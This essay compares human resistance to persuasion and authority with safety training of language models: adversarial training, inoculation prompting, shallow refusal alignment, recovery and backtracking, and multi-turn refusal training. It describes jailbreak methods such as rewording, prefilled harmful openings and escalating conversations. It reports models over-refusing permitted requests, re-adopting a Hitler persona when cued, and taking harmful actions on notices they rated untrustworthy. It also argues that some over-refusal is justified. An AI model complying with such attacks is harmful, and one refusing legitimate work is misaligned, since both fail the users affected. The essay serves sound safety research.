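Sagarin and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, used resistance training to teach students to ask whether the authority in an advertisement was legitimate, for example whether he was a real expert on the product or just someone dressed as one. In the first study, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive, so students had not simply become suspicious of all advertising. In a second study, the effect extended to advertisements that had not appeared in the training,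 lasted for some time and appeared outside the laboratory.

The third study dealt with people's belief that advertising fools others but not themselves. Sagarin and colleagues had participants judge an advertisement and then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. This demonstration made the training more effective, and it worked better than just telling participants they were vulnerable.

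People similarly overestimate how well they would resist an authority, as the predictions in Palermo showed. Shelton's participants read about other people's obedience and then obeyed her. They might have taken the lesson more seriously if they had first seen themselves obey. But the analogy is loose, because people fooled by an advertisement don't know that anything is wrong, whereas many of Milgram's participants did.

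Teaching people to spot false authorities might not have helped Milgram's participants. His experimenter was a school biology teacher playing a part, but participants met him in a Yale laboratory and had no way to tell. By the standards Sagarin and colleagues taught, he was a legitimate authority, so the training might even have made participants trust him more. They would have needed to learn that a legitimate authority can give a wrongful order.

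Milgram's results also suggest that doubts about an authority's credentials don't protect people very well. When he moved the experiment from Yale to an unknown research firm's shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the same version at Yale.

### Training employees to spot phishing

Many companies use a method much like Sagarin's demonstration to protect themselves against phishing, in which criminals send emails that appear to come from a trusted source, often a manager or the IT department. The company sends its employees fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks on the link sees a page explaining that they have fallen for one and how to recognise the next. This is called embedded training because the lesson comes at the moment of the mistake.

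*School of Phish* (Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2009), an early trial, tested embedded training on 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University. People who received the training were less likely to give away information in response to fake emails up to 28 days later, but just as willing to click on links in genuine ones. This suggests they had become better at telling fake emails from genuine ones, not just more cautious.

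Larger trials have been disappointing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed about 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make them more resistant and seemed to make them more likely to fall for later phishing emails, perhaps by giving them a false sense of security.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and varied what people saw after clicking. Employees who had recently completed their annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. Embedded training, shown after a click, had an average benefit of only 1.7 percent, according to heise online's *Improvement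 of only 1.7 percent*.

Most employees spent hardly any time on the training pages, so the trial mainly shows the effect of training that people can close whenever they like. The University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training* reports that those who completed an interactive version were less likely to fall for later emails. But employees chose whether to complete it, and those who did were probably more careful to begin with.

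Ho and colleagues also found that with some types of material, people who had completed more training sessions were more likely to click again. Employees received a session only after clicking, so those who clicked most readily would have had the most sessions even if the training did no harm.

These results may differ from Sagarin's because the students in that study had to pay attention, while hospital staff were reading email between other tasks. If so, showing people their own mistake works only when they stop to think about it, and an organisation would have to set aside time for that. Phishing is also an imperfect model of pressure from authority, because many people click out of haste or curiosity. An employee who suspects an email can ignore it, and nobody stands beside them telling them to go on.

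### Learning to cope under pressure

Stress inoculation training takes its name from the same medical analogy as McGuire's method, but it prepares people for stress instead of arguments. The psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed it in the 1970s to treat anxiety and anger, and armed forces and emergency services later adopted it. Trainees first learn how stress affects them, then practise ways to cope, such as slow breathing or telling themselves what to do next, and finally use these skills while the trainer gradually increases the pressure.

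*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Training correlated at .51 with lower anxiety about performing, at .37 with lower anxiety in general and at .30 with better performance. With groups of equal size, a correlation of .30 corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of inoculation against persuasion.

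This method seems to suit obedience experiments better than McGuire's does. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, stammered and protested, so their difficulty was more that they couldn't bring themselves to defy the experimenter than that they believed him. Graded pressure could prepare people for this difficulty. A trainee might first refuse a polite request, then an impatient order, and finally an angry superior who says the trainee has no choice.

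But coping with stress can help people obey as well as refuse. If Navarick is right that participants quit to escape their own distress, someone who has learned to stay calm while a man screams in the next room has less reason to stop. Armed forces use stress training largely to help soldiers carry out orders under fire. The results that Saunders and colleagues combined don't show whether the training would make people more likely to obey or to refuse, because performance was measured by how well people did the assigned task.

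What trainees rehearse therefore matters more than how calm they become. The junior doctors in Friedman's trial practised challenging a senior doctor. If they had learned only to control their nerves, they might have carried out the senior doctor's mistaken instructions more smoothly.

### From resisting an argument to refusing an order

McGuire warned in 1961 that it would be risky to apply his results to other kinds of attack, including one by "a physically present authority figure". His students only had to say what they believed after reading a passage, whereas the participants in Milgram's study had to act, and many obeyed while saying it was wrong. The businessman who muttered that they should stop kept that belief without any inoculation.

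Even when no authority is involved, inoculation changes what people believe more than what they do. In the meta-analysis of 40 recent studies, it reduced people's stated willingness to share misinformation by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for belief. The 2023 meta-analysis found no significant effect on willingness to share. Both findings are based on what people said they would do. The American Psychological Association's statement mentions one experiment in which inoculated people liked and shared less misinformation on a simulated social network, but none of the field studies it covers measured whether people shared less.

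Persuasion does play some part in obedience, though. The experimenter assured people that the shocks did no lasting damage and that he was responsible for whatever happened, and a trainer could rebut both claims in advance. Authorities who want someone to do harm tend to use a few familiar justifications, and rebuttals worked best in McGuire's experiment when people later met the same arguments.

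In the task from Caspar's 2021 study, refusals of shock orders would rise from 20% to 43% if inoculation completely cancelled the effect of hearing a scientific reason for the orders. Participants would still obey more than half of the orders, and the real gain would probably be smaller because inoculation rarely gives complete protection.

Rebuttals would also do little against the polite "Please continue" that usually kept Milgram's participants going, because it contains no argument to rebut. A person who gives in to it instead needs practice staying firm when someone repeats an order.

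## How does adversarial training of models compare with inoculation of people?

Adversarial training prepares a language model for attacks by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail. Like inoculation, it exposes the learner to attacks in advance, but the two methods work differently, and some of their measured results are opposite.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the version of a model that does best against the worst attack on each example:

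min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ in Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example pairs an input x, such as a harmful request, with the right output y, such as a refusal. Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input, and δ is one of them. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. The inner max finds the allowed change that causes the largest loss on an example. E averages these losses over all examples, and the outer min selects the parameters that minimize this average.

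Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, so engineers repeatedly search for a damaging change and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss it causes.

Suppose a simple filter scores each request on how suspicious its wording is and how harmful its meaning is. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and refuses if the total is above zero. A harmful request scores 2 for wording and 1 for meaning. An attacker can raise or lower the wording score by up to 3, but the meaning score by only 0.5, because the attacker must still ask for the same thing. The loss is how far the total falls below 1.

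With both weights at 1, the total is 3 and the filter refuses the request. The worst change turns the clues into −1 and 0.5, so the total drops to −0.5 and the filter lets the request through. Training then adds half of each changed clue's value to that clue's weight.

| | Weight on wording | Weight on meaning | Total, original request | Total after the worst change | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
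| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| After one round | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After two rounds, the filter gives no weight to wording, which the attacker controls, and relies on meaning. A third round on the same changed request would lower the weight on wording to −0.5. An attacker could then get through by making the wording more suspicious, which would lower the total to about −1.6. Engineers therefore search for new attacks after each adjustment.

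The filter works well in this example because it has a reliable clue to meaning. To stop this attacker, a filter based only on wording would have to refuse every request above −1, including many harmless ones.

Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to notice, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. To make classifiers more robust, they trained them on pictures altered in this way. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated the method as a min-max problem in 2018.

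### From pictures to prompts

An image of a panda still shows a panda after small changes to its pixels, so such changes are a natural choice for Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make. Text has no such obvious limit, because people can word the same harmful request in countless ways.

The most direct form of adversarial training for language models is to search for wordings that make the model comply and train it to refuse them. This is slow because each search has to try many candidates. Engineers can save time by instead altering the numbers that represent the words inside the model, or the numbers it computes while producing a reply, called activations. The altered numbers need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

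Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that such methods fail against simple rewordings because they start from a fixed list of requests. A model may withstand an elaborate attack but comply when someone translates the request into another language. Their method starts with a harmful answer and uses a text generator to write prompts likely to produce it. They trained models on 16 such prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and also altered the models' word representations.

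They then tested the models on 100 other harmful requests with five kinds of attack, and counted a model as failing on a request if any attack succeeded. They also used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look risky, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

| Adversarial training | Harmful requests broken by any attack | Safe prompts answered |
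|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Altered word representations | 88% | 46% |
| Altered internal activations | 94% | 44% |
| Searched prompts and altered representations | 77% | 46% |
| Newly generated prompts and altered representations | 36% | 46% |

The older methods did well against most of the attacks. Against the one that used altered word representations, for example, four of the five attacks succeeded on no more than 13% of requests. Nearly all the remaining failures came from naturally worded prompts written by a text generator. The new method protected much better against these prompts, and the model answered about as many safe prompts as it did after training with the older methods.

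Training can also follow a model's failures as they appear. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) attacked the latest version of a model before each round of training, then trained it to respond to the successful attacks as it would have responded to the same requests without the attack. After five rounds with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked fell from 100% to 14%, but the share of safe prompts the model answered also fell, from 84% to 31%.

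These percentages depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Hu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded on 18% of requests to their own trained version of Qwen2.5-14B. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released model, attacks succeeded on 44%. Most of the gap comes from an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request. That attack succeeded on 35 of 100 requests in the second test and on none in the first. A figure such as 14% is a minimum, because a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

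*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes training that combined altered activations with just 66 statements from personality research and used no harmful requests. Afterwards, almost no attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A related paper, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.6 times fewer errors than a comparison method across six tests of harmfulness.

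Both papers report that the models stayed useful, and Merzouk's team found no loss on standard benchmarks. But such benchmarks can miss over-refusal. After Akhondzadeh's training, Qwen stopped answering most of the safe prompts, yet its score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. The success with personality statements is also weak evidence about people, in whom personality predicts refusal only weakly.

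### Weak doses or strong ones?

McGuire weakened the arguments he showed people because a full-strength attack might have persuaded them. In adversarial training, by contrast, trainers look for the most damaging attack available. They can do this because they fix the right answer in advance, so the training step pushes the model towards a refusal however convincing the attack is.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the strength of the training attacks matters. They trained one model on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, which failed even against an undefended model. When the two models answered about the same share of safe prompts, the model trained on strong prompts resisted 78% of the generated attacks and the model trained on weak ones resisted 39%. A model trained on a single strong prompt per behaviour resisted 46%, which was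 still more than the model trained on 16 weak ones.

Researchers could test this on people by showing one group a weakened argument and another the full-strength version, and giving both groups the same thorough rebuttal. If people learn as models do, the second group should resist better later. If it does worse, the likely reason is that people absorb the attack along with the rebuttal, which would support McGuire's caution.

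"Dose" can also mean the amount of training material. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) mixed false claims into a model's training data, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. When these examples made up 5% of the data, four models rejected an average of 76% of new false claims, up from 46%. Raising the share to 20% in one of the models helped little more and lowered its score on general knowledge. They base the method on inoculation theory but do not weaken the false claims, so the study does not test whether a weak attack protects better than a strong one.

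### Warnings and rebuttals

An inoculated person can repeat the rebuttal and apply it to similar arguments. Adversarial training changes a model's parameters without necessarily giving it a reason to refuse. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests from Hu's version of Qwen, 99.7% were identical, while their own version gave almost 100,000 different replies. A stock phrase can block a request just as effectively as an explanation, so the success rate of attacks doesn't show whether a model has learned anything like a rebuttal.

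Researchers can also give a model a warning and a rebuttal in its instructions, much as McGuire gave them to students. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Beyond Belief*. They showed five models 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or changes to a schedule, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated how credible a notice was. A user then asked it to act on the notice, and the model had simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages.

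A bare warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. Adding examples and rebuttals to the warning never made it work better, and sometimes made it work significantly worse. People show almost the reverse pattern, since rebuttals can protect them well and reminders of the threat add little.

The models also acted on notices they had rated as untrustworthy, in 27% to 99% of cases depending on the model. This resembles the behavior of Milgram's participants, who kept pressing switches while saying it was wrong. However, a credibility rating is only text the model produces, and it may not reflect anything like a participant's belief that he was hurting someone. The user's request seems to play a large part in the models' behavior. When users only forwarded a notice and left the model to handle it, harmful actions fell by almost half, but so did correct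 actions on genuine notices.

Warnings also made some models too cautious, the same problem critics found with inoculation games. For Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. In the notation used earlier for people, H rose from 71% to 93% and F from 11% to 52%. The model acted less often, but it also became worse at telling false notices from genuine ones, with d' falling from about 1.8 to 1.4.

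Training gave better results. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. Harmful actions by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78% to 27%, while correct actions on genuine requests barely changed (98% to 97%). This doubled d', a measure of how well the model distinguishes false requests from genuine ones, from about 1.2 to 2.4. Harmful actions by Google's Gemma-2-9B fell further, from 87% to 16%, but it also failed to act on more genuine requests.

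The benefit depended partly on asking the model to rate each notice first. Without that step, the trained Llama model still took 71% of the harmful actions, and the result varied considerably between training runs.

The matched pairs probably explain much of the gain in discernment, because a model can't do well on them by always refusing. People might benefit in the same way. A trial could train one group of nurses on wrongful orders only and another on an equal mix of wrongful and proper orders, then test both on new orders of each kind. If the comparison with models holds, the group trained on the mix should have the higher d'.

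### Breadth of protection

On average, inoculated people resist new arguments about as well as those they have already seen rebutted, but adversarially trained models tend to have gaps in their resistance when the training attacks had little variety. In Hu's experiments, raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of new prompts of the same type from 54% to 22%. Raza and colleagues found partial transfer between topics: a model trained only on false claims about health rejected 84% of new false claims about health and 65% of those about politics and science. They did not test how often it rejected true claims, so a general tendency to reject claims could account for some of the transfer.

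Researchers could easily test the effect of variety in people. They could rebut the same argument for two groups, showing one group a single wording of the argument and the other group 16 wordings, and then compare how well each group resists a seventeenth.

### Decay and boosters

Inoculation fades as people forget it, but the protection a model gets from adversarial training doesn't fade with time, because the model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again.

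However, later training can weaken a model's defences. Kanaan and colleagues trained comparison models on genuine notices alone, and the rate of harmful actions rose from 78% to 97% for Llama and from 87% to 99% for Gemma. Training to carry out legitimate requests had made the models more likely to carry out harmful ones. Employees who spend months following legitimate orders might change similarly, and researchers could test for this separately from forgetting.

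A booster for people mostly repeats the earlier lesson and helps them remember it. Retraining a model adds attacks that its last version failed to resist, so it is more like teaching a new lesson. Retraining can also worsen over-refusal. After one round of Akhondzadeh's training, attacks still succeeded against Llama-3-8B on almost every request, but the model answered most safe prompts. After seven rounds, attacks succeeded on 8% of requests, and the model answered 44% of safe prompts, compared with 80% before any of this training. Repeated boosters might also make people increasingly suspicious. Researchers could check this by measuring how often people reject true claims after each booster.

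### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting shares its name with McGuire's method but works on a different principle. When training data teaches a useful skill together with a bad habit, engineers can train the model with an added instruction to show the habit, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the habit much less than it would after ordinary training.

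Tan, Woodruff and colleagues showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, a model picked up both habits. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They suggest that training changes a model most when the training text is hard to predict. The instruction already makes the Spanish predictable, so the model has little pressure to develop a general habit of using it. No instruction makes the capitals predictable, so the model learns to use them. The nearest human parallel may be an actor who behaves cruelly because the script requires it and doesn't become cruel offstage.

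This procedure has no attacker and nothing to rebut. It also tends to work better with a stronger dose, whereas a vaccine uses a weakened one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions which drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards. The correlations ranged from .57 to .90 in four of their five tests. The fifth was uninformative because none of the instructions drew out any bad behaviour from the untrained model. The method was also sensitive to wording. Replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective.

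Inoculated models can often still produce the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same format as the training data. Inoculation almost eliminated this in most training runs. But when the researchers put the training instruction back in the prompt, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. In some runs, even an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back.

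*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that revive a behaviour most strongly put the model into an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that ties the bad behaviour to an invented word. This variant has the same weakness, as cues related to the training setting raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.

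The weakness matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train production models. Dubiński and colleagues think that models in such training probably learn from their own answers, so they tested this too. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely, with an instruction asking for false answers. When they later included the instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 11.6% of them if it had learned from its own answers, and to 21.6% if it had learned from another model's.

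Reminding a model of its training instruction can bring the behaviour back. Inoculation theory doesn't predict a comparable effect in people, because reminding someone of an argument they have learned to rebut should help them resist it.

### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal is the main drawback of adversarial training, and individual words trigger much of it. After Akhondzadeh's training, Qwen refused 68% of safe prompts containing a word with a second, dangerous meaning, up from 8%. One response described stopping a computer program as inappropriate and then explained how to do it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless words that appear in harmful training requests and become triggers for refusal.

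Harmless training examples reduce refusals of safe prompts if they are similar enough to the harmful examples. That paper's remedy is to train on harmless requests containing the same trigger words, which worked better than adding ordinary harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests that look like attacks, for example because they involve role play. Even ordinary requests help prevent a model from refusing every safe prompt. In a one-round test by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered 76% of safe prompts when its training included ordinary conversation and none when it didn't.

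Deciding which requests a model should accept is harder. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help getting round a rule. They generated 1,290 cases, most involving rules that were plainly unjust, imposed without authority, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. In one case, the user was a journalist living under authoritarian censorship. Control cases involved fair rules that a model should not help anyone evade.

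Eighteen model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where breaking the rule was justified. This figure includes sympathetic replies that suggested a lawyer or a complaint but didn't give the help requested. The models failed to help in 95.8% of the control cases, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two. Treating the control cases as wrongful requests and the others as acceptable ones gives a d' of about 1.0, with a strong bias towards refusal.

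More permissive models were not necessarily better. xAI's Grok 4 helped in 58% of the justified cases, the highest rate, but it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, so its d' was only about 0.6. In more than half of the replies that gave no help with an unjust rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed.

In these cases, refusing the user supports whoever made the rule. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model resists authority, and could partly reflect deference to it. Milgram's refusers defied the person giving the orders to protect someone else, whereas a model that won't help the journalist leaves the censor's orders in force.

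Developers can make a reasonable case for accepting some over-refusal. Suppose that wrongly refusing a request costs 1 unit, that answering a harmful one costs k units, and that a share p of similar-looking requests are harmful. Refusing all of them is cheaper when:

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (k + 1)

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing makes sense when more than about one request in 1,000 is harmful. That might be realistic for questions about making weapons. A model usually can't check who is asking, and an attacker can try many times and share whatever works. A model that helped whenever a rule sounded unjust would also be easy to deceive, because it has only the user's account, and the user can make up the injustice.

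The argument is much weaker when little harm can follow. If a harmful answer is only twice as bad as a needless refusal, more than a third of the requests would have to be harmful to justify refusing them all. Pattison and colleagues looked separately at cases where helping required no dangerous knowledge, and the models still failed to help in 59.6% of those where breaking the rule was justified. Some of these cases may have carried other risks, such as legal trouble for the user. But helping a tenant get round a discriminatory housing rule is far less dangerous than helping someone make a weapon, so a developer who accepts over-refusal of weapons requests needs a separate reason to accept it for requests like the tenant's.

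## Does practice in refusing make models hold out as a conversation escalates?

Adversarial training mostly prepares a model for a single hard request, whereas Milgram's participants faced up to 30 orders in a row. Many objected early but still went on. Similarly, a language model may refuse a harmful request made outright, then comply when the user approaches the same goal over several messages. Developers have responded by training models to stop partway through harmful answers, retract what they have written, and refuse late in a conversation.

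### Why refusals depend on the first few words

Ordinary refusal training usually has two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. It then writes its own answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind that gets high ratings from people or another model, which for a harmful request is a refusal.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the request and everything written so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training. In harmful answers, the two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar probabilities to later ones. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

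Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings account for much of the model's avoidance of harmful answers. The version without refusal training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned from ordinary text how such a sentence usually continues.

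The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the product of two parts, one for its first token and one for the rest:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

Suppose training lowers the chance that the model begins a harmful answer from 50% to 0.1%, but leaves the chance that it finishes one it has begun at 90%. The chance of a complete harmful answer drops from 45% to about 0.1%, so the model looks safe in an ordinary test. But if a harmful answer does begin, the model still finishes it nine times in ten.

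Ordinary training does little about the second part. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start. A model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so training doesn't correct it there.

Llama almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the opening itself. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

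A model is more likely to finish a harmful answer once it has begun one. This resembles Milgram's experiments, in which refusals peaked at 150 volts and few participants quit afterwards. The pattern in people could arise because those most inclined to stop had already left. That can't explain the model's behaviour, because the researchers supplied a harmful opening for every request, including those the model would have refused. Nobody can run the same experiment on people, because a participant who has given 20 shocks has chosen to give them. It therefore remains unproven that starting a series of shocks makes people more likely to continue.

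Further training can also easily weaken shallow refusals. When Llama was trained to summarise conversations, a harmless task, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers limited how far that training could change the first five tokens of its answers, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues also trained the model on answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In their printed example, a user asks for step-by-step instructions for building a bomb. The answer begins "Step 1: Gather phosphorus", then breaks off mid-step with "I cannot fulfill your request." Hardly anyone would write such a text, so ordinary training data contain almost nothing like it.

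The researchers put together 256 sets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and adjusted the model to minimise:

α × E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

E is again an average over the examples. The first term is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after k tokens of the harmful answer. It counts only the refusal, so it doesn't train the model to write the harmful opening. Half the time k was 0, which gave an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model's answers y′ to harmless requests x′ close to what they were before. The researchers set α at 0.2, which gave harmless requests four times the weight of harmful ones.

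The table shows how often the model went on to give a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Answers to ordinary instructions stayed nearly as good, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. But such a test can miss over-refusal, as it can with adversarial training. The training also helped less against an attack unlike its examples, cutting that attack's success rate by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

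Some of Milgram's participants said they wouldn't continue and then did, so this kind of practice might have helped them. Most refusal training for people begins before the trainee has done anything wrong. The two-challenge rule for junior doctors comes closest to a recovery example, because it prepares them for when their first objection fails.

The random break-off point also avoids a weakness of if-then plans, which rely on a cue that may never appear. Trainers could use the same method by starting each exercise after the trainee has already followed a few improper instructions, and varying the number.

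Rehearsal in people and recovery examples in models have similar results, as far as anyone has measured. Junior doctors who learned to challenge a superior did so more firmly two weeks later, and models trained on recovery examples stopped partway far more often. The mechanisms differ, because training directly raises the probability that a model refuses, while a person who knows what to say may still lack the wish or the nerve to say it.

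However, *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that scripted examples cover only a few of the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own responses. It argues that models learn to recover better through reinforcement learning, which rewards their own successful attempts. The human equivalent would be to find the point where a trainee gave in during an exercise and have them try again from there.

Training in stages can also make refusals hold further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard training over a whole answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Stress inoculation training for people also proceeds in stages, but the similarity is superficial, because the human stages teach someone to keep functioning under mounting pressure.

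### Taking back what has begun

A recovery example leaves the harmful opening in the answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to write a reset marker when its answer becomes unsafe, and then start again. The user never sees the discarded text, but the model can still draw on it while writing the new answer. The method allows one reset per answer, and the second attempts were almost always safe.

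Starting a long answer again because of one bad sentence is wasteful, so the method in *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model return to any point in its answer and replace only the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the procedure further by having the model output the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. The 2026 paper also reports that a model trained on the 2025 method's data did significantly worse on a set of chat requests than one with standard training.

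To retract an answer, a model needs some internal sign that it has gone wrong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes such a sign. The researchers took the marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The model's internal state at that point distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the answers were. The state at the last ordinary word before the marker was much less informative.

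A pattern in a model's numbers may have little in common with a person's awareness of doing wrong. The model's case resembles that of the businessman who protested but kept pressing switches only in that both can be described as a sign of recognition without the matching action.

Milgram's participants also had no way to take back a shock. People can retract a harmful step only before it takes effect, as when a doctor cancels a prescription before anyone gives the drug. A model that has already sent a payment or a message is in the same position as the participants, because deleting its words wouldn't undo the action.

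### Practice on whole conversations

The methods described so far all work within a single answer. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole conversations. Before each reply, the model wrote a short assessment of what the user really wanted and then its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. Half of the training conversations led up to a harmful request. The other half were harmless but similar in form and length, to discourage over-refusal.

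The researchers knew in advance which conversations were harmful, so a simple rule could set the reward R for the final turn:

R = 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it; otherwise R = 0

The rule requires a reply because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing REFUSE and nothing else.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column averages five sets of harmful conversations, the second covers the set written by human testers, and the third uses XSTest, the collection of safe prompts that look risky.

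| Version of the model | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, human-written set | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained to imitate safe conversations | 75.9% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
| Told to write a decision, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Told to write a decision, then trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |

If we count safe replies to harmful requests as refusals, discernment (d') rises from about 1.5 to 2.1 between the first and last rows of the table. The model seems to have become both better at telling harmful requests from safe ones and more willing to refuse. But the safe prompts were single requests, so we can't tell from the table how often the model would refuse someone in the middle of a long, harmless conversation. On a second set of safe prompts, refusals rose from 30% to 54%. The harmful conversations also followed fixed scripts,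 while a real user could adapt to each refusal.

The decision line works like an exit point at every turn. For Llama, adding the line without training raised the rate of safe replies by only six percentage points. This fits Caspar's scanner pilots, where nobody used the button to disobey. Qwen3-8B improved much more with the line alone, from 46.1% to 71.8%, and training then raised its rate to 93.4%. The results for people and models are therefore only partly alike, since an exit point can have little effect by itself but the size of the effect depends on the model.

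Noticing a problem did little good without a decision to stop, both for the model and for many of Milgram's participants. When the researchers removed the decision line but kept the assessment, the trained model did worse on the human-written conversations than the original model had. Many of Milgram's participants likewise said that the learner was in pain but kept giving shocks.

When the researchers forced a model's decision to be REFUSE, the reply was safe in every case, even before training. Some participants who announced that they were stopping gave in when the experimenter answered them, whereas nobody can argue with a model between its decision and its reply.

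Ma and colleagues rewarded only the last turn because the earlier turns in these conversations looked innocent. When they spread the reward over every turn, the model became less safe. Their method therefore teaches a model to recognise when a conversation turns harmful. In Milgram's experiment, by contrast, every switch hurt someone, as far as participants knew.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) extends training on conversations to models that handle images as well as text. It turns single requests into conversations of up to ten turns and trains the model on those. In one four-turn example, the original model went from giving neutral advice to giving unsafe instructions, while the trained one kept refusing to give harmful details and suggested safe alternatives.

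Models may get better at holding out in conversations without practising on them. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five models only on single requests and tested them on seven kinds of harmful conversation. On average, the models gave in 28.98% of the time, compared with 52.81% after earlier training methods. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 1.23 points.

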